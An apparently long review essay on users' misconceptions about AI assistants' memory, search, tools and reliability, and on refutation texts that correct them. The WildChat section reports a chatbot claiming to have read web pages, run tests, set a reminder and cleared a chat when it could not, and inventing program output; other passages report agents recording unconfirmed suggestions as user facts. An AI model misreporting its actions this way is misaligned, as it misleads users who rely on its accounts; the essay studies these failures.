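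The beliefs have understandable origins. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups and found that people build folk theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. All three could mislead the teacher. The term "machine learning" suggests that the machine learns while she uses it, and within one chat it appears to. If she compares it with a human assistant, she may also expect it to remember the rule next week, as a person who had apologised and fixed the grade would.

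### Corrections that do not last

Two weeks later, the teacher opens a new chat and pastes in marks for another class. She checks the grades but skips the 70s, the ones most likely to be wrong, because she believes she has already dealt with that problem.

A correction can therefore make the assistant more accurate but leave the teacher with more wrong grades. In OpenAI's own tests, as reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Suppose her correction carries over to new chats 71.3% of the time, and without it the assistant would give every 70 a B. Before the correction, she checked the 70s and caught 90% of the errors, so 10% of the 70s kept the wrong grade. Afterwards, the assistant gets about 29% of the 70s wrong, but she no longer checks them, so all of those errors remain.

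The product can also save an incorrect note. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of the long-term memory of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. If the teacher's assistant suggested moving the boundary for an A to 65 and she ignored the suggestion, the assistant could later treat it as her own rule.

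*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents use memory, includes cases in which an outdated memory still influenced an agent's answer even though the agent recognised a newer one. In other cases, an agent took a memory that was correct for the user and applied it to other people or to a shared decision. Users who think the model remembers nothing have no reason to suspect either problem. If one of them asks for a dinner menu for eight guests and every dish is vegetarian, they may not realise that the assistant is following a note about their own diet.

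Corrections within a single chat can also introduce new errors. Programmers sometimes ask an assistant for a fix and then for the full program with the fix included. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier version exists only as text in the model's input, so the model is not guaranteed to change only what the user asked it to. A user who rechecks only the corrected line can miss a new error 50 lines further down. The same applies to a contract or a table of grades that a model rewrites in full.

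Looking at the stored notes helps, but AI Toolbox reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail the memory feature can use. Programmers have more places to look. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of how developers manage a coding agent's memory, asked 12 developers about conversation history, configuration files the agent reads, and memory the system manages itself. It would be quicker for the teacher to include the rule with each new list of marks, and then check a few of the 70s anyway.

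### Treating the model as a search engine

Users can also be wrong about where an answer comes from. Some Americans told pollsters that ChatGPT looks up answers in a database, and some of the people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* pictured it as a "super searcher".

People who work in technology can hold this belief too. Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied 24 employees of a large international technology company who used a chatbot to find information. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), which summarizes the study, reports that 17 of them mentioned search when describing how the chatbot worked, while only 9 mentioned ideas such as language models. Many judged answers by simple features such as length instead of the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in some incorrect answers.

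The chatbot in that study was an agent that could call tools to find information, so the employees were partly right. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss the same study, the employees commonly and wrongly expected the chatbot to follow fixed rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup, and its answers to reflect what it had retrieved rather than its training data.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court case from 2023, a lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A legal search engine may return irrelevant cases, but it lists only cases that are in its index. Someone who thinks ChatGPT works the same way has a reason to check whether a case helps the client, but not whether it exists. Asking ChatGPT whether the case is real would not be an independent check, because the same model would write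 that answer too.

Lin notes that courts responded by ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, and that some of these orders cover AI use in general instead of the specific risk of invented sources. A lawyer could comply with a general disclosure rule and still file an invented case. Requiring someone to find every cited case in a legal database would address the mistake directly, even if the lawyer didn't understand language models.

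Connecting a model to a search tool changes this risk, because the product can link to pages that the tool found. The answers are often better too. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4's factual accuracy rose by 32.6–49.0% when the prompt included search results. On questions about scientific papers, an agent that retrieves and reads whole papers had a precision of 85.2%, against 73.8% for experts with doctorates who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Users who dismiss such a system because they have heard about invented court cases would rely on it too little.

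Even when a model links to real pages, it writes the answer itself, so it can cite a page for a claim that the page does not support. For example, an answer might state that a drug halves the risk of relapse and link to a real trial that found this only in patients under 40.

A user who has learned from *Mata* that models invent sources may click on the link, see a genuine paper and accept the claim. Checking that the source exists works well for a model with no search tool, but here both right and wrong claims would pass. If they pass equally often, the check doesn't help the user tell them apart (discrimination, *d′*), and it may make the user more willing to accept the answer. To catch the error, the user has to look for a passage that supports the claim, which takes longer and may require some knowledge of the subject. The summary of Brachman's study recommends that products show which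 sources they checked and which they used in the answer, which would at least show users where to look.

### Expecting tools that are not there

A user also has to know whether the product searched at all. O'Brien and colleagues studied this kind of expectation in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its settings are public, so the researchers knew it could not browse the web, run code, accept files, produce images or recall earlier conversations.

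The team started with 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code. Language models flagged possible cases of eight mistaken expectations, and a researcher then read every flagged conversation. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these contained at least one of the eight expectations. The table shows the four most common. A refusal here means an explicit statement such as "I cannot" anywhere in the conversation, and the last column uses internet addresses as a stand-in for users.

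| What the user appeared to expect | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 18% (26 of 144) |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% (7 of 77) |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% (7 of 70) |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% (0 of 62) |

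Only eight conversations showed a user expecting the chatbot to remember an earlier session, and seven showed a user expecting it to act on their own computer. In five conversations, the user tried to reset the chat, usually by typing just "clear". The chatbot had no such command but never said so, and once replied "Understood!" Users who believed the reset had worked would not have known that the old messages could still influence the next answer.

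O'Brien and colleagues inferred all these beliefs from what people typed. Someone who asks a chatbot to open a link may expect it to succeed, or may just be testing it. Others may have pasted in a whole homework assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, without thinking about what the chatbot could do. The researchers marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. They describe their counts as lower bounds, so 450 out of 11,429 is not an estimate of how common the misconceptions are. Some beliefs also don't show up in a log, such as the belief that the same prompt will always produce the same answer.

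The chatbot's replies are easier to interpret because the researchers knew what it could not do. Only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal. In others, the chatbot wrote as though it had done what the user asked. It described the "key points" of a documentation page it could not open, but those points were about a different method from the one on the page. It claimed to have tested a program on another website. When a user asked which of 11 numbers add up to 389, it wrote a program and then displayed invented output that included two numbers not on the user's list.

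One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a given web address. The chatbot could not see the data, so it guessed the names of some columns, and the program failed. The chatbot then told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that the columns existed. A user who believed the chatbot had read the file would have looked for the fault in the data rather than in the guessed column names.

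Fabricated replies might also explain why some expectations last. A chatbot that only produces text can't easily fake a picture, and nobody in the sample asked for non-text output in two separate conversations. (With 62 users, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.) The chatbot rarely refused requests to read web pages, and users repeated those requests most often. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that users who got a clear refusal may have stopped using the chatbot, in which case the difference in repeat requests would be weak evidence of what anyone learned.

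The refusal rates for calculations, code and non-text output also need some caution, because the researchers left out conversations in which the user seemed happy to receive a Python program instead. This probably raised the rates. It can't fully explain the high rate for images, since the same rule applied to calculations, where refusals were about as rare as for web pages.

Many current assistants can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now succeed. OpenAI's 2023 models could also have used tools if the people running the WildChat chatbot had connected them, so users cannot determine what a product can do just from knowing which model it runs on. Asking the assistant is also unreliable, because some replies in WildChat claimed abilities that the chatbot lacked.

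### What an agent can reach

One WildChat user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The chatbot said it had set one for 2pm, although it had no calendar, no clock and no way to contact the user later. An agent connected to a calendar could give the same reply truthfully. The user would have to know whether the chatbot had such a connection, or look in the calendar, to tell whether the reply was true.

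False beliefs matter more when an agent can send email or spend money, because the user may have to approve an action within seconds from a short description. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) argues that what an agent is and can do remains poorly specified. Users must therefore fill the gaps with what they already believe about similar products.

An AI agent might ask an office manager to approve booking a venue for 14 May and paying the £600 deposit. If he believes the agent has access to the office calendar, he will assume the date is free. But if nobody has connected the calendar, the agent may have taken the date from an old email. He can also make the opposite mistake and believe the agent can read only what he types into the chat. He may then let it write to the venue without checking whether the message includes the budget from a connected folder.

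People's beliefs about how chatbots work with other companies' services also affect such decisions. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), participants described what they thought happens when a chatbot helps them plan travel. Everyone who tested ChatGPT pictured it as a go-between. One said that it sends the user's data to Expedia, a travel site, and returns information and a link, so the user finishes on Expedia. A participant who tested Google's Gemini imagined that Google Hotels would receive their name, contact details and credit card number.

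If the chatbot only returns a link, the user can check the dates and price again on the travel site before paying. An agent that can pay removes that step, so someone who still expects a payment page may approve the booking as a draft and then find that the agent has already bought a non-refundable room. The study does not show how often this happens, because the participants were describing travel searches, not approving purchases.

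Errors in an agent's memory can make its requests for approval harder to judge. Suppose an agent proposes ordering the same catering every month and the office manager never replies. Its memory may wrongly record that he wants a monthly order, and its next request might read "Place your usual monthly order?" Before approving it, he would need to know that "usual" can come from the agent's own suggestion, and check whether he has ever placed such an order.

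## False beliefs about when models are reliable

A user who knows what a product remembers and what it can access still has to judge how often its work is right. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity photographs 200 receipts and asks an AI assistant to copy the amounts into a spreadsheet, add them up and explain which costs qualify for a tax refund. She can't check everything, so she relies on three inferences that are reasonable about a human bookkeeper but can each mislead her about a model. A bookkeeper who explains the tax rules confidently and in detail probably knows them. One who understands tax law can surely copy a number from a receipt. One who got last month's accounts right will probably get this month's right too.

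### Confident and detailed answers

A fluent explanation is much weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. People who don't know a subject usually struggle to talk about it fluently for long, but a language model has learned to write fluent text on almost any subject and does so whether or not its answer is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation. Some people saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the model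 was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

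For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, depending on the model. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a *d′* of about 1.0 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations did not convey most of it to readers.

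Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions that spanned the models' range of internal confidence, and the models answered only 50–63% of them correctly, so readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

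In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at discriminating right answers from wrong ones (54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, on the same measure as before). Length therefore changed how readily they accepted an answer (the criterion, *c*).

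Readers gave lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure", so they can make use of expressed doubt if the product supplies it at the right time. By default, though, the models' wording did not reflect their internal confidence well. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People prefer detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may teach models to write persuasive ones. Also, once the answer is part of the model's input, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

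Most of the readers had no expertise in the subjects. Those who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly were not significantly better at judging the answers, but self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise. An accountant would probably judge the treasurer's tax explanation better than she would.

All three models in these experiments are now old. More recently, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested a workaround that might occur to users, asking the model how hard a question is before trusting its answer. Models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked how often the models succeeded. Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on problems the model had rated as easy. This may be partly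 because an extra detail can't lower accuracy on problems the model already got wrong. On problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time, accuracy fell by about 21 points.

### From hard tasks to easy ones

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict a model's performance on one question from its answer to another. They call this the human generalization function and write it as

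$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x′* is a question the person has seen it answer, and *b* is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will answer a new question *x* correctly.

To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, since few people see a link between, for example, television comedy and arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would probably change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples.

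People generalised in consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT distinguished them 81% of the time, using the text of the questions and whether the first answer was right. A simpler method that ignored the text did so 60% of the time. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people hardly change what they expect of a model in chemistry when it answers a simple question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to lower their expectations when it gets that question wrong.

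The way we judge what a person can do works less well for language models. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants predicted other people's answers quite well and models' answers much worse. Ashesh Rambachan's explanation is that models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". Meta's Llama-2, for example, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which footballer was playing in which position in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

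As a result, a user can get less reliable answers from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tests the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects. If that user asks 100 questions in each subject, 100 of the 300 answers are wrong. The second user also gets twice as many right answers, so the more capable model is worse for the user only if the wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the extra right ones.

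Vafa and colleagues also report that real models show this effect when mistakes are costly, but the evidence is thin. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 did best when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally. When misplaced trust counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 out of 1, but the top model scored only 0.392. With that weighting, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would have given all eight models a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions they failed. A gap of about one percentage point, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, is little reason to think that people misjudge better models more.

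In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a difficulty level at which users could safely stop checking. They tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks, and rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it. The models did better on questions that people find easier, so difficulty is a useful guide on average, but they made errors even at the lowest difficulty levels. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. It showed no clear improvement on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions.

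Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", even though it succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". They also found that early models often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. Users therefore lost a warning sign they had been able to rely on.

Those models date from 2020 to 2023. Some apparent failures on easy questions in other tests also came from flaws in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked widely used sets of questions by hand and found that, in most sets, the majority of models' supposed errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. After the researchers removed the flawed items, almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every set.

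In late 2026, models' abilities are still uneven, most visibly with images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compares models on 21 basic visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the outright leader in 11 of them but trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. For 16% of the 2,876 questions, all eight models tested before Astra was added failed all three attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual puzzles to misperceiving the image, and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. The treasurer's assistant may therefore explain the tax rules correctly and still read a creased "7" as a "1", a mistake she would hardly expect from a bookkeeper who knew tax law.

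Checking an answer with a second assistant is less reliable than it seems, because models tend to fail in the same ways. When at least five models failed a puzzle in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

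Difficulty for people does not always predict difficulty for models, even on average. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on models that mark pupils' short answers, and found that agreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict whether models would match their marks. Zhou measured difficulty differently and on a different task, so both findings can be true. A user who delegates marking should not assume that straightforward questions are safe to delegate.

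### From one right answer to consistent ones

The treasurer might test the assistant on one receipt before giving it the rest. That would be a sensible test of a person, because someone who can read one receipt can generally read another like it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of current models.

The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants that change the wording, objects or layout. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so one wrong answer out of 16 means failure.

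The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. They also solved every question family at least once, so they could do the tasks. But on average they passed only 85.8% of families when every answer had to be right. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

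A short calculation shows how a high score on a single try can hide unreliable tasks. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If every question carried the same 3% risk, independently of the others, the model would get all 16 answers right in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. One pattern that fits both figures is a model that never fails in 86% of families, and is right 78.6% of the time in the other 14%:

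$$0.86 + 0.14 \times 0.786 \approx 0.97$$

$$0.86 + 0.14 \times 0.786^{16} \approx 0.86$$

A user who tests an unreliable task with one question will get a right answer almost four times out of five. A right answer lowers the chance that the task is unreliable only from 14% to 11%, while a wrong answer, in this simplified example, proves that it is unreliable. People are therefore right to change their minds more after an error than after a success, as they did in the research by Vafa and colleagues. Repeating the question also helps, because three tries at an unreliable task in separate chats would produce at least one wrong answer about half the time.

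The concentration of errors helps oversight, because users can learn where a model fails (its error boundary) only if the failures have a pattern. In the exam, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, according to figures in Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Questions with an image were therefore at least roughly twice as likely to be answered incorrectly as questions without one. The most common problems were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

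The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models' scores. Yet users may take a model's success at counting the mugs in a picture as proof that it will never miscount, although no one would be surprised if a person did.

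Consistency also varies between models that look similar on a single try. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten similar versions of each instruction. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 followed 96% of the standard versions, and all ten versions in 88% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. Someone who tried each model once would probably have concluded that both could write to a set length.

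Rojas points out that small error rates matter more when an agent takes many steps. If each step has an independent 3% chance of going wrong and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 23-step task correctly just under half the time. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents can sometimes notice and fix their errors. But a user who has seen the agent perform each step well once may not expect any failures.

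### Distrust that is out of date

Some users have the opposite problem, because they learned about models' weaknesses several years ago, when people were advised that models can't calculate, reason or find sources.

Each of these beliefs had a good basis. Zhou and colleagues note that early models failed at sums as simple as "20 + 183", so nobody used them for addition. The chatbot in the WildChat conversations could not open web pages. Many current assistants, however, have tools for both tasks. On reasoning, Kelly and colleagues list gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. In more ordinary work, the models in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* answered nearly all the questions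 correctly, although their few errors were concentrated in questions that required probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge.

Users lose more by rejecting a model's work as the model improves. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a user who rejects them all loses 60 right answers and avoids 40 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If 97 are right, it must do more than 32 times as much harm. Some medical and legal decisions may still meet that standard, but most requests do not.

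Outdated distrust can also lead users to check the wrong thing. If the treasurer remembers that chatbots can't add, she may type all 200 amounts from the spreadsheet into a calculator. The totals will match, because the assistant used code to add the same numbers. But she won't have compared any amount with its receipt, so she will miss the "7" that became a "1" and still feel that she checked the work thoroughly.

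This kind of distrust tends to last, because people who avoid using a model for a task don't see it succeed. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which university students could use GPT-4 during short quizzes in autumn 2023. The students relied on it little overall, and those who began with an unproductive pattern of use often continued it in later questions. The study took place when few students knew the tool well, and a student who wants to learn may have good reason to ignore an assistant's answer. Its results show that people don't always adjust quickly after a poor start, but they don't measure how common outdated distrust is now.

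Neither "models can't calculate" nor "models can calculate" is accurate as a general rule, because the result depends on whether the product used a suitable tool, which the user can often see in the conversation.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

As models improve, users have fewer errors to find and tend to miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for rare, faint signals. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

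People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe and his colleagues with simulated baggage X-rays suggest that rarity mainly changes people's criterion, making them readier to decide that nothing is there, and does not make them much worse at telling pictures with a target from pictures without one.

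Signal detection theory shows why a sensible user would do the same. Suppose a user has a *d′* of 1.5, and accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers. In the first and third rows, the user has chosen the criterion that minimizes total harm.

| | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
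|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of answers are wrong | 155 | 45 | 181 |
| 2% are wrong, and the user is as cautious as before | 15 | 5 | 222 |
| 2% are wrong, and the user has relaxed | 4 | 16 | 8 |

If the model improves and the user stays just as cautious, about 94% of the answers they reject are right, so they learn to ignore their suspicions. This does less harm overall than staying cautious, but they now catch only 18% of wrong answers, compared with 77% before. Fewer errors still remain in the work (16 instead of 45), but nearly all of that improvement comes from the model. The user's review removes only 4 of the better model's 20 errors, so an organisation can't count on it to catch the last few mistakes.

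The example assumes that *d′* stays the same, which may be optimistic. Zhou and colleagues found that human supervisors often overlooked models' errors on difficult questions, and when a model stops making obvious mistakes, most of those that remain are plausible. However, the vigilance experiments used pictures and moving pointers. Someone who reads a model's answer has more information to judge it by and can look things up, so we cannot infer from the figures for missed tools how many errors users of chat assistants miss.

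Telling the treasurer to pay closer attention is unlikely to help much if only 2 of 200 amounts are wrong. After a hundred correct amounts, she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. She could instead compare the total with the charity's bank statement. If every receipt has a matching payment, a single misread amount would make the two totals differ, even if she had barely looked at the individual receipts.

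## Explaining how models work and refuting false beliefs

The simplest way to correct a false belief is to say that it is false and explain what is true, which a company can do on a help page or a school on a single sheet of paper. Researchers have tested such texts on science misconceptions since the 1980s, and several teams have recently tested short lessons on people who use chat assistants. The lessons often changed what people said they knew or planned to do, but there is much less evidence that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

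### Why a text should state the false belief

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. An ordinary explanatory text gives only the explanation. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers can read an ordinary text about next-token prediction, agree with every sentence, and never notice that it contradicts their belief.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory of why it helps to mention the misconception. The theory assumes that information stays in long-term memory, so no text can delete the old belief. But a text that states the old belief alongside the correct account brings both to mind at once. The reader can then notice the conflict and is more likely to recall the correct account next time. The theory fits Shtulman's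 evidence that old intuitions survive in people who have learned the science.

Danielson and colleagues found no evidence that "backfire effects", in which stating a false belief spreads it, are widespread. Psychologists once took these effects seriously, and the concern applies to explanations of language models. Fewer than half of the Americans in the Searchlight poll thought that ChatGPT looks up answers in a database, so a text that opens with this idea would introduce it to some readers.

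### What the trials found

Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) describes a typical experiment in which 152 college students read misinformation and then one of two corrective articles. Students whose article gave only the facts kept more misconceptions than those whose article first called out the false claims.

Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons of this kind, with 3,869 participants, and found an advantage for refutation texts that Danielson and colleagues describe as moderate. Danielson's team then carried out a larger analysis of 76 studies with 10,265 participants. They measured the advantage as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by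 0.37 and lowered inaccurate ones by 0.38, compared with other texts on the same subject. A *g* of 0.37 means the average reader of a refutation text scored higher than about 64% of people who read the other text. Refutation texts had no significant effect on readers' attitudes or emotions.

Both teams looked for moderators, meaning features of the text, the readers or the study that make the effect larger or smaller, and neither found one that mattered. Schroeder and Kucera examined features such as text length, the use of images and readers' age. Danielson and colleagues examined 26 moderators, including the scientific field, how controversial the topic was, how coherent the text was, and the delay before the test.

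Danielson and colleagues conclude that refutation texts work consistently, but their results suggest the effect could vary considerably between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which they would expect the effect in a new study to fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26. The average is well established, but a particular text may do nothing, and nobody knows how to predict which ones will fail. There was also very little data on some moderators. Only four studies took place outside a course and with no teacher or researcher present, which is how most people would read a help page. Their average effect was 0.24 when the researchers compared only final scores, and 0.58 when they took earlier scores into account.

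*Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* reports a trial in which the refutation made no difference. Students answered questions about blood flow and pressure, read a text on each question, and then answered similar questions. All the texts gave the right answer and explained it, but one group's also contained a sentence about a common misconception. That group's average score rose from 36% to 59%, while the other group's rose from 34% to 57%. The refutation may have made no difference because the students had just answered the questions, so any misconception was already in their minds when they read the explanation. If so, it may help to ask users what they expect a chatbot to do before explaining what it does.

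Explaining why a belief is false may matter less than the theory implies. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* reviews an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on false beliefs about learning and the brain. Some participants read only "This statement is false" after each myth, while others also read an explanation of about 56 words. Both versions reduced belief in the myths equally, and the reductions were still similar a month later. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues found that, a week after reading corrections, participants were more likely to have dropped a misconception if they had found its correction believable.

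Users could easily doubt a correction that contradicts what they see a chatbot do. Someone who reads that a chatbot does not look up its answers, and then watches it search the web and list its sources, has good reason to disbelieve the correction. It therefore has to mention the search tool, even though this makes it longer.

### From stated beliefs to later judgements

Most of these trials tested what readers believed, usually soon after reading. To help users oversee a model, the correct belief has to come to mind later, when they are reading the model's answer about something else.

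*Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports three experiments in which people read refutation texts and then other texts that were likely to bring the misconceptions back to mind. In the transfer experiments, the misconceptions interfered less when people read the second text soon after the first. When the gap was longer, readers could not transfer what they had learned. A user who reads about invented citations on Monday may therefore fail to think of them when a citation appears in a letter on Thursday.

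How long the effect lasts also varies. Danielson and colleagues cite one study in which the advantage of refutation texts lasted six months, and another in which the effect of correcting myths about autism faded, even among people who knew a lot about autism.

The kind of test also affects the result. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts explained the science better in their own words than readers of ordinary texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions. Neither test measures how well users oversee a language model.

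*The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning* describes a better way to measure belief in a myth separately from its use in reasoning. Participants said whether statements about learning were true and judged the reasoning of people in short scenarios. In one scenario, a student who considers himself a "kinesthetic learner" decides to move around while studying. Participants could call the learning-styles myth false and still approve of the student's plan.

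Researchers could adapt this to chat assistants. A scenario might describe a man who needs the exact wording of a clause in his lease, asks an assistant that has never seen the lease, and copies its answer into a letter. A participant who agrees that models don't look things up, but sees nothing wrong with what the man did, has learned the statement but not how to apply it.

Some evidence suggests that refuting a false belief can change what people do if they get help applying the correction. In *Optimizing self-organized study orders*, students learned to recognise painters' styles. Mixing painters works better than studying one at a time, but many students believe the opposite. A lesson that refuted such beliefs and prompted students to reflect on their own learning led them to use better study strategies. Because the lesson did both, we can't tell how much of the change came from the refutations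 alone.

### Teaching a new category first

Danielson and colleagues caution that correcting one claim does not necessarily reorganise related ideas, and that deeply rooted ideas may need longer and more interactive teaching.

According to Chi's theory, teachers should correct misconceptions that put a process in the wrong category by teaching the right category before the subject itself. James Slotta and Michelene Chi tested this in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training* (2006). One group of students took a computer lesson on emergent processes, such as ink spreading in water, and another did a computer task that taught nothing about them. Both groups then studied the same text about electricity, and the first group understood electric current better, judging by their explanations and solutions to problems.

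A similar lesson could come before an explanation of how a language model produces an answer, but the lesson would take longer than reading a refutation, and users would not learn from it which answers are wrong.

### A refutation of "it looks the answer up"

A refutation text for the database belief could read as follows.

> A program called a language model writes a chat assistant's answers a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a vast amount of text, rather than looking them up in a database as you may think. That is why the assistant can give two different dates for the same event if you ask twice, or describe a book that nobody wrote. Some assistants also search the web and usually show links when they do, but the model still writes the answer, so it may not match the linked page. If you need an exact name, number or quotation, it's best to find it in the original source.

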